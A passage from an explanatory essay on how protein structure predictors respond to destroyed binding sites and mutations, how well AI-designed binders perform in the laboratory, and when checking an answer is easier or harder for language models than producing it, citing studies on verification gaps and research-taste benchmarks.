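Design programs use structure predictors to find new proteins, called binders, that attach to a chosen target. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* describes two approaches. One trains a generative model to propose binders directly. The other, known as hallucination, repeatedly adjusts a sequence to raise a predictor's score for the binder-target complex. The program BindCraft does this with AlphaFold 2, an earlier model from Google DeepMind. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, BindCraft then redesigns the residues outside the binding surface to make the protein easier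 to produce. Finally, it discards designs that fail a series of checks, including minimum AlphaFold 2 confidence scores.

### Destroying a binding site

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) describes a counterfactual test of four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. The main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a negatively charged tail, which positively charged side chains in CDK2's pocket help hold.

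The researchers identified the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 ångströms of ATP. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.) They replaced all 11 in three ways. The first version used glycine, whose side chain is only a hydrogen atom, to remove the contacts with ATP. The second used phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily rings should fill the binding pocket. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

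For comparison, Masters and colleagues simulated the physical forces between the atoms, using a method that encourages ATP to leave the pocket and return, and estimated how likely it was to be bound:

| Residues around ATP | Chance that ATP is bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | All place ATP in the pocket, as in the real structure |
| All glycine | 42% | All keep the same binding mode |
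| All phenylalanine | 0% | Two keep ATP fully in the pocket, two shift it but stay close |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% | All keep ATP in the pocket |

When the change to glycine removes every important side chain, the models predict the same binding, and the simulation suggests that ATP would often still bind there, since it also touches the backbone and nothing blocks its way. This result looks the most striking, but the other two changes are better evidence that the models neglect physics. For those changes, the models put ATP where it can't stay in the simulation, and atoms overlap in several of the structures. The simulation is only approximate, and Masters and colleagues didn't make the altered proteins in a laboratory.

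The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the test on MEK1, an enzyme not in that data, with a drug-like molecule in its pocket. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the original structure wrong. The other three models placed the molecule almost correctly and kept it there through all three changes.

The researchers also tested AlphaFold 3 on a standard set of 285 complexes. They counted a prediction as correct if the molecule's root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) was below 2 Å. RMSD is the square root of the average squared distance between the predicted and real positions of the molecule's atoms. More than half of the correct predictions stayed correct by this measure after the researchers destroyed the binding site, whichever replacement they used. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 reproduced the original position in 78% of cases with the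 site intact and in 42% to 52% after the changes, so it responded to many of the changes but far from all.

Even if a co-folding model can't indicate that a molecule doesn't bind, and so has to put ATP somewhere, it could put it on another part of the surface or give the structure a low confidence score. Masters and colleagues found that the share of unchanged positions depended little on confidence, so a user couldn't rely on the score to detect these errors.

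### Changes the models noticed

Some changes to the bound molecule did have an effect. In one test, the researchers added methyl groups one at a time to glucose bound to an enzyme. Each group takes up space and prevents a hydrogen bond. In the simulation, the chance that glucose was bound fell from 91% to 81% with one methyl group, to 6% with two and to zero with three.

Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket as soon as one methyl group was added. Masters and colleagues count this as the right response, but according to their own simulation, it came too early. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the sugar out gradually and left it nearby, while Boltz-1 kept it close to its original place even with every methyl group added. None of the four models reproduced the sharp drop at the second group.

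In the other test, the researchers replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying up to three positive charges, which the pocket should repel. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved the molecule. With three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket but left its ring-shaped end in place. That prediction is reasonable because the ring hadn't changed. These models have evidently learned something about charge and crowding, but they often still place a molecule in a familiar pocket when charge or crowding should keep it out.

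The same bias appears with a real drug, whose binding position is known from experiment. Zovegalisib binds to a mutant form of the enzyme PI3Kα in a hidden pocket, away from the place where ATP binds. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* reports that every model tested, at every setting, put the drug in the ATP site, about 16 Å from its true position. The models got the protein's overall fold right.

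Current models are better at predicting protein–drug complexes that resemble known ones. Jang and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3, Protenix and ESMFold2 correctly predicted 61% to 64% of the complexes in a general benchmark, but only 21% to 29% in a set chosen for its low similarity to known complexes. The second set may be harder for other reasons too, but a model that calculated binding from physical forces should be less affected by unfamiliarity.

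### Mutating whole proteins

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested whether AlphaFold 3's predictions respond to changes throughout a protein. They took 200 proteins whose structures became public after the model's training data ended. In each, they replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and finally 70% of the residues, choosing replacements that should do the most damage, such as a large polar residue for a small oily one. They concentrated on the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to form the protein's core.

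To compare the predicted structures, they mainly used the TM-score. The two structures are first laid over each other as closely as possible, and then

TM-score = (1/L) × sum over all residues of 1 / (1 + (d/d₀)²)

Here L is the number of residues, d is the distance between a residue's positions in the two structures, and d₀ is a reference distance that grows slowly with the protein's length. For a protein of 150 residues, d₀ is about 4.6 Å. A residue in exactly the same place contributes 1, a residue 4.6 Å away contributes 0.5, and one far away contributes almost nothing. A single misplaced loop therefore lowers the TM-score only slightly but can greatly increase the RMSD. A score of 0.5 or more usually means that two structures have the same overall fold.

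Single-chain proteins kept the same predicted fold on average with 40% of their residues replaced, as did over 40% of complexes with several chains. Most single-chain proteins also kept their predicted fold with 10% of their residues deleted. The surfaces where chains meet were much more sensitive, and about half no longer matched the original prediction once 20% of residues were replaced.

Nobody had determined the structures of the mutants, so these comparisons use AlphaFold 3's prediction for the unmutated protein. Some of the milder mutants might keep their fold. But few proteins would fold normally with 40% of their residues replaced by harmful ones, so an unchanged prediction in that case is very probably wrong.

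The researchers also tested 15 fold-switching proteins, which can adopt more than one fold. They aimed the mutations at regions that earlier experiments had linked to switching, yet the average TM-score was still 0.63 at mutation levels up to 40%. This would be stronger evidence if every mutation were known to cause a switch. Feldman and colleagues mostly used their own scheme to choose the replacements, so it is unclear which fold each mutant would adopt.

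### Why the predictions barely changed

Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on structures memorized from training. But the predictions were just as stable for proteins with no close relative in the training data, so memorizing particular relatives can't be the whole explanation.

The alignment probably matters too. Masters and colleagues point out that a database search after altering a binding site will very likely return the same related proteins. Most of the model's input therefore stays the same and still describes a protein with a working site. This would also explain the results for unfamiliar proteins, because a protein can have many relatives with known sequences even if none has a known structure.

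ESMFold, which predicts structure from a single sequence without an alignment, fits this account. Its predictions changed sharply when 20% to 40% of the residues were replaced. For one protein with 40% replaced, the TM-score against the original prediction was 0.29 for ESMFold and 0.75 for AlphaFold 3. However, ESMFold is less accurate on ordinary proteins, and a prediction that changes isn't necessarily right. The two models also differ in more than their use of alignments.

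Inferring a protein's fold from related proteins works well for natural proteins because evolution removes most mutations that ruin a protein, so those with similar sequences nearly always have similar folds. The training data also consist almost entirely of stable proteins, which gives a model few examples of mutations that destroy a fold. Similarly, the data for the taxi model trained on shortest routes included no examples of drivers recovering from a wrong turn. As the inductive bias probe suggested for orbits, a model can predict familiar cases accurately without relying on the forces involved.

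### What confidence scores measure

Co-folding models get their confidence scores from a part of the network that learns to estimate how closely a prediction would match the experimental structure. One common score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each residue or atom. A value above 70 generally means the backbone is right, and above 90 the details are probably right too. Other scores rate the whole structure or the interface between two molecules. None of these scores directly estimates how tightly the molecules bind.

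AlphaFold 3's confidence fell slowly as Feldman and colleagues mutated more residues. Its average ranking score was 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20%, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction. The score fell clearly below that threshold only at the 40% level.

The researchers also checked confidence against experimental structures, using 100 unmutated proteins. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 each generated five structures per protein, and the one with the highest confidence was the most accurate only 16% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the measure. Random choice would be right 20% of the time. However, the five structures were usually almost equally good. When the highest-confidence structure wasn't the most accurate, its TM-score was lower than the best one's by an average of 0.01 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.02 for AlphaFold 2, and by at most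 0.17.

Confidence was more useful for telling which proteins a model had predicted well than for ranking five similar structures, where the order means little. For AlphaFold 3, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes, so a low score is a helpful warning.

Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 was more confident when its training data contained a similar structure, with a correlation of 0.39 for single chains. They interpret this as a sign that confidence partly measures familiarity. Confidence could still be a sensible estimate of accuracy, because predictions for familiar structures may be more accurate. But familiarity becomes misleading when someone changes the chemistry and leaves the protein looking much the same, as Masters and colleagues did.

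### Hundreds of unpublished structures

Altered proteins show how models fail in extreme cases, but drug developers mostly want to know how well models handle new molecules and ordinary proteins. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) had unusually good data for testing this in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. While looking for antiviral drugs, they had used X-rays to determine how 551 small molecules bind to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They had not published these structures, so no model could have trained on them. The data were clear enough to score the models' predictions for 489 of the molecules.

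AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 Å of their true positions, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program that uses approximate physics to fit molecules into a fixed protein structure, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 was almost as accurate on molecules that differed from those in its training data, so it wasn't simply copying the nearest known example.

The test was easier in one respect, because all the molecules bind in the same pocket and up to 326 earlier Mac1 structures were public before the models' training data ended. The models could learn where molecules bind and which contacts matter from these structures, so they only had to predict how each new molecule fits. The PI3Kα results show what can happen when the correct pocket is unfamiliar.

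The models also predicted the protein's movements poorly. In 20 of the structures, a loop of Mac1 had shifted by about 8 Å, leaving the pocket open, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these shifts. It predicted 4 of 19 cases in which the backbone had twisted, and wrongly predicted a twist in 8 others. Contacts between neighbouring proteins in the crystal may have caused some of the movements, and the models had no information about those contacts. AlphaFold 3 often placed the molecule correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that it has learned patterns of interaction rather than a deeper physical picture.

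Diffusion models can generate many structures for the same protein, but these may not show how it moves, because they may all be close to one familiar shape. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites evidence that AlphaFold's correct predictions of alternative folds often came from structures in its training data. Jang and colleagues report that, for receptors that change shape when a drug activates them, AlphaFold 3 got both the drug's position and a key helix right in 49% of 69 complexes. *A curated benchmark for cofolding models on kinase conformational states* offers a more direct test of what the models have learned. It uses enzymes whose shape changes when a drug binds, so a model that relies on memorized structures should tend to predict the shape the enzyme has without the drug.

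### Whether a molecule binds at all

Every one of the 551 molecules was known to bind, so Kim and colleagues also tested the harder question of which molecules bind in the first place. They used molecules that earlier projects had selected by docking and then tested in the laboratory against three other proteins. The table gives each method's AUC for telling binders from non-binders, where 0.5 is chance:

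| Target | Molecules tested | Binders | Docking | Boltz-2 affinity | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 201 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 247 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | about 0.71 | about 0.71 | 0.46 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence was of little use here, and for the dopamine receptor it was slightly worse than chance. Boltz-2 did better because it has a separate part trained to predict affinity, but it clearly beat docking on only one target, and docking is about 10,000 times faster. The earlier projects had used docking to choose the molecules. Kim and colleagues think this gave docking an advantage, though the projects had deliberately included some molecules with poor docking scores.

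These results fit well with those from the altered binding sites. A co-folding model seems much better at predicting where a molecule would sit if it binds than at predicting whether it binds. Nearly all the complexes in its training data are examples of successful binding, so it can become very accurate about position without learning much about whether a molecule will bind.

Models can predict to some extent how tightly molecules bind. For 202 of the Mac1 molecules with measured potency, Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the measurements. But its average error was about 1.6 kcal/mol, while guessing the average potency every time would have given an error of 0.93. After Kim and colleagues corrected the scale of the predictions with a straight-line fit to the measurements, the error fell to about 0.7. Boltz-2 was better at ranking the molecules than at predicting their actual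 values. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found large differences between targets, with Boltz-2 doing better where the binders resembled molecules in its training data.

### Designed binders in the laboratory

Designs based on structure predictors have succeeded in the laboratory more often than earlier designs, even though the predictors respond so unreliably to chemistry. According to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, earlier methods that used physics-based energy calculations generally succeeded with fewer than 1% of designs. *BindCraft* (2024) reports that 10% to 100% of its designs bound, depending on the target. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* later tested the program on short chains, which it wasn't made for. The program produced binders for the cancer-related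 protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, but none for the immune proteins PD-1 and PD-L1.

Stark and colleagues gave BoltzGen, which uses a generative model, a stricter test. They chose nine targets for which no similar protein had a known structure with a binder attached. For each target, BoltzGen generated 60,000 proteins and the researchers tested 15. They found nanomolar binders for six of the nine targets. A separate set of nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, also succeeded on six. These figures count targets with at least one good binder, so they aren't comparable to BindCraft's rates per design. Results were weaker for small molecules. Nine of ten designed proteins bound one of two small molecules, but the tightest Kd was about 30 micromolar, and experts using a specialised method had already made a low-nanomolar binder for one of those molecules.

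In a larger trial from August 2026, language models made the design decisions. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview a 16,000-word guide to binder design and access to open-source design programs. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran the programs and ranked 30 designs at the end of each campaign. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Of the designs ranked first, 49% bound.

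Success varied enormously between targets. Of 90 designs for each target, 72 bound to the immune receptor TREM2, but none bound to the bacterial protein MBP. The co-folding scores were almost no help in predicting this. MBP and the two other least successful targets had median scores between 0.68 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, while VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound, had a median of 0.72.

Within a target, the scores were more useful. Shanehsazzadeh measured them by average precision, which is higher when binders are nearer the top of the ranking. The mean was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The real benefit was probably larger, because the models had already used similar scores to discard most of their candidates. But among the binders, scores correlated only weakly with binding strength (0.16).

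### How design works anyway

Part of the explanation is that design programs can propose proteins close to the kinds that structure predictors have learned, whereas Masters and colleagues deliberately chose changes that nature would rarely produce. Claude's designs had new sequences, and 98% of those tested had no match of 30% or more in the public database of protein structures. But their shapes and positions were more conventional. Most consisted entirely of helices, and for eight of the ten targets with a known natural partner, at least 91% of the designs were aimed at the surface where that partner binds. Designs with other shapes succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 28% for the all-helix designs, although this comparison doesn't control for the target or the design program.

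One of the targets, BBF-14, was designed by computer and so has no evolutionary history. Only 3 of 90 designs bound it, which is weak evidence that the programs depend on patterns from nature. Designs for MBP, a natural protein, did even worse, and BindCraft had previously produced binders for BBF-14.

Another part is selection. Suppose 2% of a program's proposals would bind. If the researchers tested 15 at random, they would have a 26% chance of finding at least one binder (1 − 0.98¹⁵). If a score raised the share of binders among the selected designs to 20%, the chance would be 96%, even though the score would still be wrong about four out of five selected designs. This assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently, and the 90 failures on MBP show that they often don't.

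A fault in an early version of BoltzGen suggests how much selection matters. It made the program's ranking of designs almost random, and none of the designs bound in tests on two targets. With the fault fixed, 8 of 14 nanobodies bound in similar tests. The two sets of designs came from different versions of the program, so other changes may have contributed.

Better predictors can also reveal design errors that earlier ones missed. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes a nanobody that attached to the right part of its target but at the wrong angle. AlphaFold 3, released after the design work, predicted the true angle, so the researchers could have used it to reject the design. This is only one case, but it shows that a model can predict from the sequence that a design will not behave as intended.

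Models may also be more sensitive to designed proteins than the mutation studies suggest. A new protein has no natural relatives, so the model has no alignment to use and must rely more on the sequence itself. When Shanehsazzadeh rescored the designs, he gave the predictors an alignment for the target but none for the binder. Feldman and colleagues argue that programs such as BindCraft get no meaningful guidance from a predicted structure that doesn't respond to changes in the sequence. That is hard to accept in full given BindCraft's success, especially since Feldman and colleagues also found that interfaces respond much more than folds to such changes. A separate concern is that many programs use the same predictor, or a close relative, both to design a protein and to score it.

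Binding alone doesn't show that a design works the way the model predicted. Stark and colleagues checked this for short proteins designed to stop bacteria growing by blocking an essential enzyme. Of 1,808 designs, 352 slowed growth by more than a factor of four. They then replaced the three residues predicted to be closest to the enzyme with alanine, which has a very small side chain. Only 54 of the 352 lost their effect. Some of the others may bind well enough without those three residues, but some probably harm the bacteria in a way the model didn't predict.

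Shanehsazzadeh's results leave a similar gap, because nobody determined the structure of any of the 354 binders attached to its target. He tested 233 of them against the mouse version of their target, and 130 bound it. If the predicted positions were right, one might expect binders to fail more often when the mouse protein differs at the residues they touch. Yet 36% of binders bound the mouse protein when none of those residues differed, and 52% did when five or more differed. This doesn't support the predicted positions, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because a simple count of differences doesn't account for which residues matter most.

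## When checking is easier than making, and when it is harder

Protein designers use programs to propose thousands of proteins that might bind a target, then eliminate most of them with scores and laboratory tests. Language models can similarly write many answers to a question and keep the one they judge best, but this makes sense only if they find checking an answer easier than producing it. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Generative AI Paradox* that generative models can produce work they don't understand, in which case they should be poor judges of it. There is evidence that models find checking easier and evidence that they judge their own work poorly, and much of this conflict comes from differences in the kind of checking involved.

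### How much a verifier helps

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define the generation-verification gap formally. In slightly simplified notation, let G be the probability that a model's answer is correct, t the probability that the model accepts a correct answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If a share α of the answers it has to judge are wrong, its verification score is

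V = (1 − α) × t + α × (1 − f)

A model that knows nothing can still get a high V by always giving the likelier verdict. If 90% of the answers are correct, approving everything scores 0.9. When users supply the answers, Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract what that strategy would score:

V′ = V − max(α, 1 − α)

When a model judges its own answers, α equals 1 − G, and the gap is defined as V − G. This version doesn't correct for guessing, so it can be misleading. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time and rejects everything it writes has a V of 0.6 and a gap of 0.2, even though its verdicts don't help choose an answer.

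For selection, t and f matter separately. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time and writes ten independent answers. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. A verifier then examines each answer, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if the verifier accepts none. The verifier accepts any given answer with probability

q = G × t + (1 − G) × f

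and the chance of submitting a right answer from N samples is

(G × t / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts anything. If the verifier never rejects a right answer (t = 1), the results are:

| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Success with ten samples | Success with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
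| 0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

After ten samples, generating more answers hardly helps, and only a better verifier would improve the results. Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that rejects half the right answers but accepts no wrong ones gives a success rate of 89.3%, compared with 76.9% for one that accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. The stricter verifier has the lower balanced accuracy, 75% against 90%, so choosing a verifier by this common measure can lead to the worse one.

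These figures assume that every answer has the same independent chance of being right. In practice, a model that averages 40% may always solve some problems and never solve others, in which case extra samples help little. If the model also tends to make a particular error that its verifier doesn't detect, as with the counterfeit programs, all ten samples may contain that error.

### The Generative AI Paradox

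The paradox is a claim about models compared with people. For a person and a model that are equally good at producing answers to a task, it predicts

u(person) − u(model) > ε

where u is a measure of understanding and ε is a reasonably large margin. West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways.

In the selective test, the model had to pick the right answer from a list. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote and chose answers for 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summarisation and common-sense questions. Crowdworkers judged the written answers and also took the multiple-choice version. The human score for writing came from the datasets' reference answers, which people had written. In 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. In 7 sets, both models did.

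GPT-4's accuracy in choosing the right summary of a news article depended heavily on the wrong options. It was always right when they described other articles, but its accuracy fell to 19% with harder options, while people stayed consistently accurate. The harder options were summaries GPT-4 had written after up to two names or other details in the article had been swapped. A person had written the right summary, so GPT-4 may partly have been choosing its own style. Crowdworkers also often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, commonly because they were longer or more elegant.

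In the interrogative test, the models answered questions about text they had just written. For example, GPT-4 wrote an article to fit a given summary, then picked the best summary from a list. Both models often made mistakes, and people reading the same texts did better. West and colleagues assumed that people would do better still on their own writing, but didn't test this.

Some of the researchers' examples are weak evidence because a careful human reader might have given the same answers as GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years saving money and sketching designs, and then one of them, Bob, sketches the house they build. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered once, which the researchers marked wrong. It also answered that the story suggested the plumbing went in after the walls. The researchers marked this wrong because plumbing normally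 goes in first, but the story mentions the walls first.

The image experiments show why the comparison with people matters. Midjourney, an image generator, produced at least one matching picture in four attempts for 63% to 85% of prompts, depending on the set. Separate models that match images to text had to pick the right picture out of two. The best of these did so 85% to 88% of the time, and people did so 93% to 100% of the time. The matching models scored lower than people, as the hypothesis predicts, even though they scored higher than the generator. The generation and matching scores are hard to compare because guessing would score 50% on the choice between two pictures. Because different models made and judged the pictures, this experiment can't show that any single model failed to understand its own work.

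An appendix to the paper reports the opposite pattern for some language tasks. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its text met exact conditions than at writing text that met them. For example, it had to write a ten-word sentence whose third word was "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math".

The freedom a request allows seems to explain much of this difference. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) makes a similar point about formal grammars, the sets of rules that define the strings in a language. Producing a valid string is trivial, because a program can apply the rules at random until the string is complete, but producing one that also meets further conditions can be extremely hard. A program that recognises strings has to handle whatever input it is given. Similarly, a model asked for a story about building a house can write whatever comes easily, but a question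 about that story has a particular answer. The ten-word sentence leaves the writer little freedom, and anyone can check it by counting.

### Recognising facts

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and the closest recent evidence comes from Davidson and colleagues, who separate three kinds of gap. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. A computational gap arises when solutions are harder to find than to check. An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating good work and producing it, and it is the hardest to measure because quality has no objective standard.

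To compare how well models produce and verify facts, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, then asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, they verified facts well above chance while producing almost none of the answers. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged their ability to produce the original facts more than their ability to verify them.

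GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed the same pattern on natural data. The researchers asked about closing values of a US stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify answers about the least documented events. They could verify but not produce answers about somewhat better documented events, and could do both for the best documented ones. On this evidence, current models aren't generally worse at checking facts than at stating them. That doesn't refute the paradox, because Davidson and colleagues didn't compare the models with people.

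In their last experiment, the model was worse at checking answers than at producing them. After it had learned a fact, they trained it on sentences that replaced the old answer with a new one. The model then produced only the new answer, but when asked to verify each answer, it accepted both. The new sentences contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong. Real reports that a company has a new director also seldom mention that every earlier report is out of date. A model trained this way may answer correctly but fail to catch the outdated answer in someone else's text.

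### Problems with short certificates

People often cite the computer science classes P and NP to argue that checking is easier than making. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In exam timetabling, for example, a computer can quickly confirm that a proposed timetable gives no student two exams at once, but finding such a timetable may take a very long search. P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, some solutions are harder to find than to check.

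Davidson and colleagues attribute the computational gap to this distinction. But the distinction concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will check a particular answer better than it can produce one. It also applies only where a short certificate exists, and many claims about an artifact's behaviour don't have one.

The input [6, 8, 1] is a certificate that the function `common` is faulty, but no number of successful runs could certify that it works for every pair of lists. A mathematical proof can sometimes do so, and a computer can check the proof reliably. But somebody has to find the proof, and it covers only the properties that somebody has written down. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, so no general method can always determine whether a program works.

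Games and proteins are harder to check than the exam timetable. A new card keeps a game fair only if it does so under every strategy players might discover, and a record of one game shows only what those players did. Similarly, a designed structure doesn't prove that the protein binds.

Checking can therefore mean several quite different tasks:

| Kind of checking | Example | What it requires | Compared with making |
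|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a fact | Is Paris the capital of France? | Having met the fact | Usually easier |
| Recomputing an answer | Does this loop end with a total of 251,502? | Repeating the calculation, unless there is a shortcut | About as hard |
| Running a test | Does `common` return [1, 6, 8] for this input? | An interpreter and the right answer | Easier, but only for the inputs tried |
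| Foreseeing behaviour in use | Will this card ruin the game? | Predicting how the artifact will interact with everything it meets | Often harder |

Recomputing an answer can still be a useful check. The same random slip seldom occurs in two separate calculations, so agreement between them is some evidence that both are right. The evidence is much weaker if the same misunderstanding affects both, as it may when one model does the calculation twice.

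A verifier that relies on tests misses every fault the tests don't expose. For example, some of CWM's contest programs passed the sample tests but failed the hidden ones.

The paradox seems most plausible for how things behave in use, and it seems to apply to people as well as models. Human game designers also find it easier to write cards than to foresee every combination, which is why they test their games.

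### Judging research before anyone does it

Choosing between research proposals also takes foresight, because it happens before there are any results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked ten researchers in the field to score them. At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

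This left 92 pairs, on which the researchers estimate that other experts would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and no other model's score was clearly different from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is too wide to rank most of the models, but even Fable 5 is still well below the estimate for experts.

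Part of the problem was that the models were swayed by the question each proposal responded to, although the instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The models may therefore be better at judging research than their overall scores suggest, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with experts. More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too little time,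 roughly ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 couldn't search the web.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Their discussions suggest that prediction is a large part of the task. In 23% of their disagreements, the experts had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21%, they weighted qualities such as importance and novelty differently, which no experiment could settle.

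*TIGER* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much such preferences vary. It describes reward models, which are trained to predict someone's ratings, here of research ideas. When trained on one PhD researcher's ratings, they predicted another's choices about 75% of the time, almost as often as they predicted the first researcher's own (77% to 80%). When trained on ratings by language models, they predicted the two researchers' choices only 46% to 67% of the time. Yet ratings by Gemini 3.7 and Claude Haiku predicted each other about 91% of the time. The sample includes only two researchers, but the results are a reason not to treat agreement among AI judges as a substitute for agreement with people.

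A model can nevertheless be very good at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing counts as twice as efficient. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The human attempts came from 24 experts, at least two per problem.

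*TasteVal* and *TASTE* both use the word "taste", but they test different abilities. In *TasteVal*, a bad guess uses some computing but soon produces evidence that it was bad, so the model can correct its course, whereas in *TASTE* the model must commit to a judgement without seeing any result. *TasteVal* measures success by results and *TASTE* by agreement with experts, so feedback may not explain the whole contrast between them. Efficiency is only one measure of progress. Sherburn reports that it has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the models' final scores have doubled about every 15 months, with no recent acceleration.

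Studies of research ideas also find that models are better at presentation than at foresight. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models proposed research using only literature available in 2025, and experts compared the proposals with papers published in 2026 without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals closest to the papers on presentation and furthest below them on likelihood of success. The ratings for likelihood of success are also predictions, and *rTaste* (2026) points out that opinions of an idea can change once somebody carries it out.

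*rTaste* also tested whether agents could choose well among their own ideas. The agents read a new paper, proposed several follow-up experiments, predicted the outcomes and picked one. Their predictions were more accurate than a base rate, but *rTaste* found no evidence that the experiment an agent picked was better than the first one it had written. A verifier that is no more likely to accept a good idea than a bad one adds nothing to sampling, however many ideas the agent writes down.

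## What evidence justifies relying on an AI-designed artifact

A generator that can't foresee how its artifact will behave may still produce a good one, but its own approval is then a weak reason to rely on it. The trust has to rest on evidence from outside the generator. The main kinds are:

| Evidence | What it covers | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The real artifact, on the inputs tried | All other inputs, and any requirement nobody turned into a test | Working out the right answers |
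| Simulation | Many conditions, including dangerous or slow ones | Anything the simulator gets wrong | Building the simulator and checking it |
| Formal proof | Every input within stated limits | Properties outside the theorem, and errors in the model of the machine | Stating the right theorem and finding the proof |
| Expert review | Qualities that are hard to write down, such as whether code will be easy to maintain | Faults that appear only in use | Experts' time |
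| Physical experiment | Real behaviour, including effects nobody thought of | Conditions the experiment left out | Time and materials for each trial |

These methods can catch different faults in the same artifact. HumanEval's tests missed a fault in the function `common`, which doesn't always return sorted output. A reader who remembers that Python sets have no order could spot this at once, and any attempt to prove that the output is always sorted would fail.

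### Patches that pass their tests

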